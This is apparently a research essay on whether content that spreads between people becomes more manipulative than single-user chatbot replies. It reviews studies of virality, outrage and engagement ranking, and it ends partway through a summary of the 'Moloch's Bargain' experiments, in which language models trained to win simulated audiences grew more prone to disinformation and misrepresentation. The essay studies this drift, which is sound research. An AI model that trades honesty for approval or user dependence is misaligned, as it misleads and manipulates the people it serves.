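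A few phrases did seem to help memes spread. Some memes said that 95% of readers "won't copy this" but that the 5% with some admirable quality will. Versions with such wording averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall. In 102 of the 144 memes where the wording appeared, the person who introduced it had used it in another meme or had a friend who had. The wording pressures readers by implying that those who ignore the post lack the quality, so it is closer to manipulation than a bare request is. But bare requests did well too. Versions containing "please post this as" were on average 2.59 times as common as versions of the same meme without it. The 10.98 figure may overstate the effect of pressure, because the memes people added the wording to may have been more popular anyway.

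The health care meme changed mainly in ways that suited new audiences. Liberals spread the original, conservatives spread versions that criticised government health care, and a joke about not being able to afford beer appealed across the political spectrum. Of the users who posted a version unrelated to health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a version about it. Selection made the meme appeal to more people, but that doesn't mean it made the meme more manipulative.

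*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that copying and pasting makes little sense now that users can share a post. Sharing makes exact copies, so new versions have to come from people who write their own posts in imitation of successful ones. AI makes such imitations easy to produce. But when people copy a prompt, as they did with the question about the devil, the chatbot writes a new answer each time. A manipulative feature of the first answer will last only if the prompt reliably produces it again, or if posters keep trying until it does.

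### What people gain by sharing

Users have their own reasons for posting, but the parasite comparison makes them sound like passive carriers. Acerbi argues that to explain what succeeds online, researchers should look at what people gain from posting as well as what appeals to readers. For example, women's research papers tend to get less attention on social media. A study Acerbi cites found that women are substantially less likely than men to promote their own papers, which may explain some of what looks like bias among readers. More generally, people post to look competent, to show which group they belong to, or to join in with what everyone else is doing.

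Selection still operates, because posts that serve these goals get copied more than posts that do not. But the effect of manipulation on sharing, the slope of *s* in the model, depends on who is sharing and with whom. In political communities, people can gain from moralised attacks on the other side. Academics who share shoddy work risk their standing with colleagues who can check it, and a study of archaeologists on X found that good news and professional achievements did better than confrontation. Acerbi also cites evidence that people know sharing misinformation can damage their reputation, and that nearly all political misinformation comes from a small group who already agree with it and strongly dislike their opponents. The slope is therefore probably positive in some groups and negative in others on the same platform, and an average over all users could hide this difference.

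The pressures on content also depend on how its creators earn money. Acerbi expects creators who depend on wide reach to give less attention to the norms of any particular community, and those who live on subscriptions to give them a lot. A creator with paying subscribers needs the same people to return each month, so the pressures on that creator's posts may be closer to those on single-user content, even though the posts are public.

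Acerbi's survey of past research also suggests that selection for any one trait is weak. Studies that predict engagement from a post's features, and directly report how much of the variation they explain, typically explain only 10% to 20%, and some explain much less. If manipulation helps posts spread, many other things affect their success too. Acerbi accepts that small effects can add up over millions of messages.

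### Foresight

Adamic and colleagues call advertisers' ability to plan, which parasites lack, a critical difference between biology and social media. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* applied the point to AI, arguing that a model that can predict what its audience will respond to can write an effective message straight away, without needing selection to produce one.

A reply to that comment argued that planning and selection usually work together. People improved how they prepared food over generations without knowing why the methods worked. Trial and error by many people may still discover more than any one model can work out. For example, the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches, yet he mentioned the sabbat only in passing. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how much the idea would help the hunts spread. A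 long lull followed his book, and the sabbat became prominent only later in the sixteenth century.

But Kramer could not test his book on readers first. A company today can have simulated readers choose between thousands of drafts, much as El and Zou did in *Moloch's Bargain*, so his example is weaker evidence of what planners can do now. Planning also weakens the contrast between shared and single-user content, because a developer can design a companion chatbot to make its user dependent without many rounds of selection.

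Foresight can also reduce manipulation. Douglas lists human control over training, model behaviour and platform features among the reasons the predictions might fail. But even if developers screen out models that set out to deceive, selection could still favour personas that mean well but spread in harmful ways.

### Posts that outlast their users

In the small model, users stop bringing in others on the day they lose interest, but a post can stay online much longer. Suppose each user's posts go on attracting new people at the same rate for a while after the user drops out. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, two extra weeks move the value of *m* at which spread peaks from 0.31 to about 0.43. Three extra weeks move it all the way to 1, because driving users away now reduces spread so little.

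This is the Curse of the Pharaoh applied to posts, and it supports Douglas's view that content can do more harm when it no longer depends on its user. However, the biological evidence for the curse is weak, and posts may face the same trade-off between fast growth and durability if the features that attract attention today soon become dated. In 2025 LinkedIn began showing users posts several weeks old if it judged them relevant. Acerbi thinks changes like this may encourage people to write things that stay valuable. A longer life online favours manipulation only if manipulative posts can still attract people weeks later.

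## What do people pass on to others, and how does it differ from what they value privately?

In the small model, the outcome depended partly on whether people share content more or less as it becomes more manipulative. Research on virality (how widely people pass content on) mostly measures something easier, such as whether angry or hostile posts get more shares. *The Psychology of Virality* (Rathje and Van Bavel, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that similar kinds of information tend to spread online and offline.

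Rathje and Van Bavel sort emotions by valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Anger is negative with high arousal, sadness is negative with low arousal, and calm is positive with low arousal. In most of the studies they mapped, negative content with high arousal spread most, such as moral outrage, incivility and attacks on political opponents. They found no study in which calm, positive content spread most.

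But positive content spread more among New York Times articles, advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology. Rathje and Van Bavel note that these studies covered non-political settings. Emotional arousal still mattered in the New York Times study. Berger (2025), in *What Gets Shared, and Why?*, reports that readers were more likely to share articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to share sad ones. They also favoured useful or surprising articles.

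### How large the effects are

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted emotional words and words that named either political side, and estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional word of these kinds, controlling for factors such as the account's follower count. The ranges below cover liberal and conservative accounts on both platforms.

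| Each additional word that | News outlets | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| names the opposing side | +29% to +57% | +58% to +180% |
| names the author's own side | 0% to +37% | −25% to +20% |
| is both moral and emotional | +10% to +17% | +5% to +10% |
| is negative | −2% to +8% | +12% to +45% |
| is positive | −11% to −2% | −5% to +4% |

Posts with words that named the opposing side also received many more "angry" and "haha" reactions. But naming an opponent is a poor measure of manipulation. One of the most popular posts from liberal news outlets, with 82,886 shares, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. A popular tweet from a conservative member of Congress told readers to retweet it to make two Democratic leaders "STOP blocking" money for small businesses. Only the tweet pressures readers, but the method counts both as language about opponents. Posts about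 opponents may also spread because the opponents have just done something important.

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for negativity. They matched 95,282 articles from 2019 to 2021 in the New York Times, New York Post, Guardian and Daily Mail to about 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts. After adjusting for other characteristics of the articles, they estimated that people posted links to negative articles 91% more often. The difference was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter (61% including retweets). Negativity made more difference when a political article was about the side the newspaper opposed. Results for sports articles were mixed.

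Bonacchi, Krzyzanska and Acerbi (2025), in *Positive sentiment and expertise predict the diffusion of archaeological content*, studied 132,230 tweets with the hashtag #archaeology and found that threatening and negative tweets spread less. Tweets with one threatening word got about 7% fewer retweets, and those with five got about 24% fewer. Positive tweets got more retweets than negative ones. The reported coefficient implies a gap of about 17% between the most positive and most negative tweets, although the paper's text gives a much larger one. Archaeologists and historians got more retweets than other users, and tweets about ancient aliens were among the least shared. But the hashtag attracts people who care about archaeology, and Bonacchi and colleagues suspect that the same people may share negative posts when they argue about politics.

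How much hostility helps a post spread also varies between countries and over time. Rathje and Van Bavel cite a study in which affection for one's own party spread better than hatred of the other party on Spanish Twitter. In Ukraine, hostility towards the other side predicted sharing more strongly than solidarity did before the Russian invasion, but less strongly afterwards.

All three large studies measured language by counting words from lists, a crude method. Rathje and Van Bavel report that word-count scores correlated with human ratings of emotion at only 0.28 on average, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for versions of the language model GPT. Random errors in such scores usually make a real effect look smaller.

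### The paradox of virality

People say they do not want the content that spreads most. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought divisive content, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not, while accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but was unlikely to. These views depended only weakly on people's politics or how much they used social media.

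Rathje and Van Bavel call this the paradox of virality, meaning that widely shared content is often not widely liked. The survey alone does not establish this, because respondents said what they thought should spread, not what they enjoyed. Someone might enjoy an angry post and still think the country would be better off if fewer people saw it. Another study they cite measured approval more directly. Hostile tweets got more likes than other tweets, but fewer likes per retweet, and human judges also gave worse ratings to tweets with few likes per retweet.

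One of three explanations Rathje and Van Bavel consider is revealed preference, the idea that behaviour shows what people really want, whatever they tell a survey. Watson and colleagues cite research that offers some support, in which people who said they wanted more positive news still chose negative stories. Those people were choosing what to read, so the gap between words and behaviour is not limited to sharing. A chatbot or news app that learns from one user's clicks could have the same problem.

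In field experiments, people who unfollowed highly partisan influencers felt better about their feeds and engaged with social media as much as before. If people had wanted what those influencers posted, they should have missed it. Rathje and Van Bavel compare social media to cigarettes, since 70% of smokers say they would like to quit. The comparison works only to the extent that people use social media compulsively, but the two also cite experimental evidence that a substantial part of its use comes from failures of self-control.

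Another explanation is that people share things to win approval, even things they would not choose to see. Social motives can interfere with judgement. In experiments, participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones when researchers asked them to consider whether members of their own party would like a headline. This does not show that participants shared headlines they disliked. Platforms may add to the problem, since Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts.

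The third explanation is that a few very active people do most of the sharing. By one estimate, about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. Most people disapprove of divisive political tweets, but the small group who often interact with politicians approve of them.

This could produce the paradox even if nobody shares things they dislike. Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000 users love hostile posts and each share 20 a week. The other 990 dislike hostile posts and each share one friendly post every five weeks. The platform then carries 200 hostile shares and 198 friendly ones a week, so about half of what people share is hostile even though 99% of users dislike it.

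This explanation fits political hostility and misinformation well, because researchers have found such concentrated sharing there. It may not fit ordinary news or jokes, which many more people pass on. Where it does apply, selection adapts content to the tastes of the most active sharers rather than the wider audience. Active sharers may also pass on hostile posts deliberately, so their sharing does not show that the posts bypassed their judgement.

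### What people read and what they share

Comparing what people read with what they share tests the difference more directly than a survey does. *The social news gap* (Bright, 2016) made this comparison for the BBC News website. Acerbi reports that the categories people read most were not the ones they shared most, and that the correlation between reading and sharing was, if anything, slightly negative. People shared stories about social welfare and about science and technology the most. Cognition and Culture's *Consuming vs. sharing information online* notes that people read stories about accidents and disasters, a category that included crime, the most but shared them the least.

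Prominence does not seem to explain this. Bright found that editors can generally influence what people share by signalling that a story is important, but not for topics such as crime and disasters. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) interprets the study as evidence that social status drives sharing more than emotion does. That is plausible, but data on whole categories of news cannot show why individual readers share.

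An article's topic also doesn't show whether it is manipulative. A careful report of a train crash belongs to the least shared category, while a misleading article about a miracle cure might count as science. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not that they valued the article or wanted to return. The BBC comparison is therefore better evidence about what attracts people's attention in private than about what satisfies them, and single-user content depends on satisfying them.

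Agarwal, Chen and Wang (2012), in *Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions*, found a similar pattern among about 8,000 articles on a large American news site. They estimated each article's click rate from visits in which the site displayed links at random, so that prominent placement would not distort the figures. An article's click rate barely correlated with the proportion of its readers who shared it. People were more likely to read about crime, politics and conflict than to share these articles on Facebook or by email, while they were more willing to share articles about science and religion. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people share articles that earn them prestige and read salacious ones in private.

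These results can be consistent with the finding that negative articles get more shares, because Watson and colleagues counted posts per article, while Agarwal and colleagues counted shares per reader. Suppose 100,000 people read a grim article and 1% share it, while 40,000 read a cheerful one and 2% share it. The grim article gets 1,000 shares and the cheerful one 800, even though readers of the grim article are half as likely to share it.

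To keep spreading, content needs someone willing to share it and an audience that pays attention to it. People's reluctance to share grim content slows its spread, but once it is shared, their attraction to threats speeds it up. Manipulative content would therefore spread well if it grabbed strangers' attention without embarrassing the person who posted it.

### Sharing with one person and with many

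Audience size also affects what people share. Barasch and Berger (2014), in *Broadcasting and Narrowcasting*, ran six experiments that compared communicating with one person and with several. In the first, 192 participants imagined a day with five events that made them look good and five that made them look bad, then described the day in an email. Participants who wrote to one friend mentioned 2.34 of the bad events on average, while those who wrote to a group mentioned 1.95 and did more to make those events sound better. Audience size made no clear difference to how many good events they mentioned.

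The second experiment used real conversations between strangers. Students wrote about a recent restaurant visit and then read their account aloud to one partner or to a group of four or five. Negative emotion words made up 1.44% of the accounts written for one partner, 0.52% of those written for a group, and 0.49% of those written for no audience. So a single listener made people more open than they were when writing for no one, and a group did not make them more guarded.

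Barasch and Berger think this happens because people focus on themselves by default, and a single listener draws their attention to someone else. To test this, they asked some participants to write down the names of the people they were addressing. The table shows how willing participants were to share things that made them look bad. Higher scores mean they were more willing.

| | One friend | Group of friends |
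|---|---|---|
| Did not write names | 3.99 | 2.37 |
| Wrote names | 4.77 | 4.51 |

Writing the names removed most of the difference. It also made people more willing to share useful information with a group, rather than only with individuals as they otherwise tend to do. In another experiment, 128 participants imagined hearing about an unadvertised sale of business suits. On average, they estimated a 77% chance that they would tell one person and a 61% chance that they would tell a group. What people share publicly may therefore include fewer complaints than what they share privately, but also less useful information.

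Most of these experiments involved imagined situations. Participants in the Facebook experiment imagined an average of 18 readers, far fewer than a viral post reaches. The negative material was also mostly about the participants' own lives, so the results do not show whether a large audience makes people less willing to attack others. Also, telling one friend a story is still sharing it, which is different from reading it alone.

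People also phrase messages differently for a large audience. Joshi and Wakslak (2013) found that speakers addressing many people described events more abstractly than those addressing one, and relied more on how desirable something was when trying to persuade. The effect on abstraction disappeared when speakers believed that the audience was homogeneous. Abstract language gives listeners fewer details to check, though it is not manipulative in itself.

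### What reputation filters out

Cognition and Culture argues that people have a reason to keep foolish, salacious or embarrassing content to themselves, because others can see what they post but usually not what they read. Its example is sex, which people read about online far more than they post about. It also suggests that people notice the harm from a post that goes wrong more than the benefit they miss by not posting, which may be why many never share anything. Concern for reputation can therefore make what people share publicly less foolish, salacious or embarrassing than what they read privately. A private chatbot conversation lacks this filter because nobody has to defend it in front of friends.

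People filter what they share to protect their own image, but this filter doesn't protect the people who receive it. Berger reports that people tend to speak well of their own experiences and badly of other people's, because both make them look good. He thinks this may also explain why people readily share moral outrage. An unfair attack on a political opponent can easily pass the filter because sharing it shows loyalty to friends who agree. Making bad news sound better for a group also improves the sharer's image, but it makes the account somewhat less accurate.

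Some evidence suggests that concern for reputation only weakly filters what people share, even where it should have a strong effect. Acerbi argues that people are more cautious on Facebook, where they know much of their audience, than on X (formerly Twitter), where they mostly address strangers. Yet Watson and colleagues found that negative articles had a much larger advantage on Facebook than on X, though they collected the data from the two platforms in different ways. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) compared reactions to public posts with reactions to public and private posts combined. The public share of reactions was 25% higher for right-leaning news than for left-leaning news, but it varied less between reliable and unreliable sources, so concern for reputation does not seem to strongly push people to share unreliable news privately.

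What people share also depends on how well they know each other. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* cites evidence that negative content spreads more between acquaintances and positive content more between close friends. People may confide their own troubles to a friend, as in Barasch and Berger's experiments, without also sending that friend angry news about strangers. AI-generated content people forward to close friends could therefore be under different pressures from content they post to thousands of followers.

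### Which kinds of manipulation sharing favours

Hostility towards opponents has the clearest link to sharing, but mainly in politics and in the United States. The large studies behind this finding are observational, so they cannot establish that making a post more hostile would get more people to share it. The evidence on threats is more mixed. Anxiety seems to encourage sharing, but the archaeology tweets show that threatening language can reduce it in a community with different tastes, and Berger notes that extreme fear may leave people too shocked to act.

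Some experimental evidence suggests that arousal increases sharing. Berger describes research in which running in place made people more likely to share content unrelated to running, though the exercise gave them no new reason to think it was worth sharing. If a post can excite people in the same way, for instance through alarming language about a trivial matter, it can gain shares by exploiting their judgement. Awe and amusement also raise arousal, so this effect favours emotional intensity more than anger in particular.

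People exaggerate even when no political opponent is involved. In research that Berger cites, people were more willing to pass on a story about catching a 200-pound fish than one about a 10-pound fish. People also distort more than half of the stories they tell, and wanting to entertain leads them to make stories more extreme. Exaggeration could therefore build up as a story passes from person to person, even if nobody intends to deceive.

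Guilt and shame seem better suited to private manipulation. According to Berger, people avoid talking about things that make them feel guilty or ashamed because doing so makes them look bad. A chatbot that makes its user feel guilty about leaving may keep that user, but it gives them little they would be proud to post. The Facebook memes with the claim that 95% of readers "won't copy this" avoided this problem by letting readers look better than most others. Flattery about one user's work or appearance also has limited appeal to strangers, who gain nothing from it.

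According to Rathje and Van Bavel, a large experiment conducted with Meta found that removing Facebook's reshare feature reduced the spread of false news and political content. This is causal evidence that easy resharing makes such content spread more, but it does not show that resharing makes the average post more manipulative, because harmless content may have spread less as well.

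## Do platforms that reward engagement make content more manipulative over time?

A ranking algorithm changes a feed as soon as a platform switches it on, but it can only choose among existing posts. Content keeps getting more manipulative only if authors respond to the likes and shares they receive, either by writing differently or by posting more often when manipulative posts do well.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

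The best evidence on ranking comes from an audit of Twitter that Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Comparing the two feeds separates the algorithm's choices from the user's own, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed.

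Participants rated tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged how the author felt, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the tweet expressed hostility towards the other side. In the table, anger runs from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and wanting to see a tweet runs from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological feeds varied between participants.

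| Measure | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

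Twitter's ranking also left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents and a slightly better one of their own side. The language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets and produced similar results, which suggests the findings don't just reflect readers misjudging the tone of people they disagree with.

The changes were modest in absolute terms. The average tweet in both feeds expressed less than "slight" anger, and people mostly wanted the tweets that both feeds showed them. But Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though people wanted the political tweets it chose a little less. This fits the paradox of virality and suggests that some tweets held people's attention through reactions they would not endorse. It is not direct evidence of manipulation, because an angry tweet can give good reasons and people may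 just be tired of politics.

The audit's figures also show why ranking alone does not make a feed steadily more hostile. If *q* is the proportion of available posts that are hostile, and the algorithm is *w* times as likely to show a hostile post as any other post, the hostile proportion of the feed is *qw*/(*qw* + 1 − *q*). If the chronological feed roughly represents what was available, the rise from 8.5% to 11.6% implies that *w* is about 1.4. The feed would then stay at 11.6% however long the algorithm ran, unless authors changed what they posted. If they responded until 17% of available posts were hostile, the same algorithm would produce a feed that was 22% hostile.

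### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten that participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed of tweets that people deliberately chose was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

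A small change to the method largely fixed this. When two tweets tied, the researchers favoured the one without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A real platform might do better, because it could search millions of candidates for civil posts from political opponents, while the simulation had only twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. But nobody used the simulated feed, so the audit cannot show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

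### What happens when researchers change real feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that changed how posts were ranked in X users' feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or opposition to cooperating with it. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feeds of some participants and added more of them to the feeds of others. Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. While people were using the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer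 flagged posts and rose by about as much among those who saw more, but the difference had faded by the final survey.

Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. People who saw more flagged posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement algorithm may therefore promote some hostility just by promoting political posts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Twitter's ranking also favoured angrier tweets among the political ones.

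A longer experiment found that platforms could reduce hostility with little downside. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the normal one among 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one) by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about as much as it has grown in the United States every two and a half years on average.

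One alternative ranking moved constructive posts up and posts with insults or moral outrage down. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, while a similar version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect. Across all five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These results are evidence against the idea that platforms need hostile content to keep people's attention. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the new ranking inserted news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

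Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking by assigning 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative. The switch had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

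The algorithm favoured political activists, who wrote 27% of the posts in its feed compared with 22% in the chronological one. News outlets' share fell from 27% to 11%. Entertainment accounts gained the most, rising from 42% to 52%, so the content that gets the most engagement is often not political.

The experiment also showed that ranking can have lasting effects even if authors don't change what they post. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. Years of ranking had already influenced whom users followed before the Twitter audit, so the audit's chronological feed did not reflect only their own choices.

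### Do likes teach people to post outrage?

Rewards can make authors more outraged only if outrage earns rewards, and it generally does. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion* and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional made a message 12% more likely to be shared.

The main evidence that authors learn from likes and shares comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline passenger dragged off a plane. If someone's outraged tweets got twice the usual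 number of likes and shares one day, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

Such data cannot prove that the likes caused the change, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through a simulated Twitter feed, then repeatedly chose one of two political tweets to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them increasingly often. The feed also affected their choices. Among participants whose feed had been 75% outrage, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet on the first try, before any likes, were about five to one.

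In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those. Likes therefore seem to teach people to post whatever their audience rewards, whether that is outrage or neutral tweets. The experiments made learning easy, because participants were told to seek likes and chose between tweets written by others, whereas people posting on their own accounts have reputations and opinions to protect.

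Other studies of mainstream sites suggest the same. In *Social approval and network homophily as motivators of online toxicity*, Jiang, Luceri and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter users became more toxic after receiving more approval than usual, especially retweets, and less toxic after receiving less. The sample, which USC Viterbi describes as about 3,000 anti-immigrant users, was far from typical. The Conversation's *Online likes for toxic social media posts* reports that people whose antisocial comments were upvoted in newspaper comment sections became more likely to post others.

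Studies of two fringe platforms that do little to moderate hate did not find this result. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed more than 110 million posts from Parler, a network popular with American conservatives. When people got more upvotes than usual on a hateful post, they did not use more hateful language in their next post, or over the following week, month, three months or six months. On Gab, a similar site, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, found that likes were followed by less toxicity in the short term, while dislikes were followed by more toxicity for up to three months.

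The audience may partly explain these failures. People on Parler could probably assume that others there would approve of hateful posts, so they learned little from an upvote. Similarly, Brady and colleagues found that feedback on Twitter had less effect on people in ideologically extreme networks and on people who had been tweeting for longer. If this is right, likes mostly affect people who are still learning what their audience wants. Measurement may matter too, because Markowitz and Taylor counted slurs, and those counts correlated at only 0.41 with a language model's ratings of hate. Hate speech also differs from moral outrage, which can be a reasonable response to wrongdoing.

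Rewards could make a platform more hostile by changing how often people post, even if no one's style changes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) found that the rate at which people received social rewards affected how soon they posted again. Suppose ten hostile users and ninety friendly ones each post once a day. If the hostile users get more likes and start posting three times a day in the same style, the hostile share of posts rises from 10% to 25%.

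### Have posts actually become more hostile?

The evidence for a long-run trend is weak. None of these studies measured whether the average post on a large platform became more hostile or more manipulative over several years. Milli and colleagues compared feeds at one point in time, and they note that the long-term effect could be larger if users have learned to write what the algorithm promotes. In that case, the chronological feed would also have become more hostile, so the gap between the two feeds would understate the total change.

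We also can't use the next-day effect on outrage to forecast how outrage will change over time. Brady and colleagues point out that the effect could be larger for politicians, whose feedback may much more than double. But if every doubling of feedback had the same effect, an author would need 32 times the usual likes to express even 10% to 16% more outrage the next day. The effect also shrinks with experience, which suggests that people adjust to their audience and their outrage then levels off. The Parler data, which cover periods of up to six months, show no sign that upvotes make hate build up.

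People's existing tastes also limit how much a feed can change their behaviour. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that altered users' feeds and found that the users most inclined towards toxic content shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw. In the paper's model, the influence of exposure on behaviour is estimated at 0.16, where 1 would mean that what people see fully determines what they share.

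Averages over ordinary users could hide faster adaptation among professionals. Acerbi expects creators who earn money from their posts to respond more strongly to engagement figures and pick up trends sooner. There are few such creators, but their posts may reach a disproportionate number of people. Experiments on individual feeds cannot detect this adaptation, because a creator with a million followers has no reason to change when a few thousand of them see a different ranking. For this reason, Stray and colleagues think a platform-wide change would have larger effects than their experiment. A language model trained on audience reactions could adapt faster than any creator, so the slow learning seen in people does not limit how quickly AI-generated content could adapt.

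### Reactions and considered satisfaction

In the Twitter audit, the engagement feed and the stated-preference feed had the same readers and drew on the same small pool of tweets. Only the signal used to select the tweets differed, and this was enough to change how angry and hostile the feed was. This complicates the comparison between shared and single-user content, because either kind can be selected using quick reactions or considered judgements.

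| | Selected by reactions | Selected by considered satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content | A platform promotes posts that get reposts and replies | A platform promotes posts that people say they want to see |
| Single-user content | A developer rewards replies that keep the user chatting | A developer rewards replies that the user still values a month later |

If viral posts are more manipulative than chatbot replies, this might be because platforms select posts by reactions while developers ask users for ratings, not because posts spread between people. In that case, a chatbot that its developer tuned to increase the time users spend on it could be just as manipulative as a viral post. The audit cannot separate these explanations because Twitter's algorithm combined signals of sharing, such as retweets, with signals of private attention, such as lingering on a tweet.

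Two signals can select for different content even when both are actions rather than survey answers. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach et al., 2025) found that petitions expressing more outrage spread more widely, which indirectly brought them more signatures. But among petitions that had spread equally widely, those expressing more outrage got fewer signatures. Petitions with more language about helping others, group identity and people's ability to bring about change got more signatures but did not spread more widely. Campaigners would therefore learn to write angrier petitions if they judged them by shares, but to write about helping others if they looked at the proportion of readers who signed.

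Platforms can also add a signal that does not come from the audience. In *Beyond Likes* (2025), a language model rated comments on principles from positive psychology, such as whether they supported people's well-being. Likes from other users led participants to favour popular comments, while the model's ratings moved their choices towards higher-quality comments. Someone has to decide what quality means, however, and users may disagree.

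Asking people whether they are glad to have seen something is in one respect better than measuring their reactions, because they can reject content that only caught their attention. It protects them less from content that they are glad to have seen but that misleads them. The participants who kept the attacks on their opponents and dropped the attacks on themselves were asked directly what they wanted, and someone who rates a flattering chatbot reply highly may also be reporting what they want.

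## What happens when language models are trained to win an audience?

People adjust slowly to the likes they receive, but a developer can collect thousands of audience reactions and train a language model on them in an hour or two. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained a model this way with a simulated audience and measured whether it became less honest. The title refers to a trade in which a model wins more approval but misleads people more often.

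### How the experiment worked

El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to win customers, votes or likes, but also to stay faithful to the source.

Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the social media task, each character saw two posts and chose which one to "like".

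The experiment compared two ways of training the model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned only to imitate the winning version. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters said they thought of each version. Text feedback gives the model more to learn from, because votes alone don't show why a version won.

GPT-4o then checked the models' output for five harmful traits, using one yes-or-no question per trait. The table shows the percentage of texts with each trait, averaged over three runs.

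| Task and trait | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.22 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
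| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and trait got worse, averaged over the two training methods. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common under both methods.

### What the 188.6% figure means

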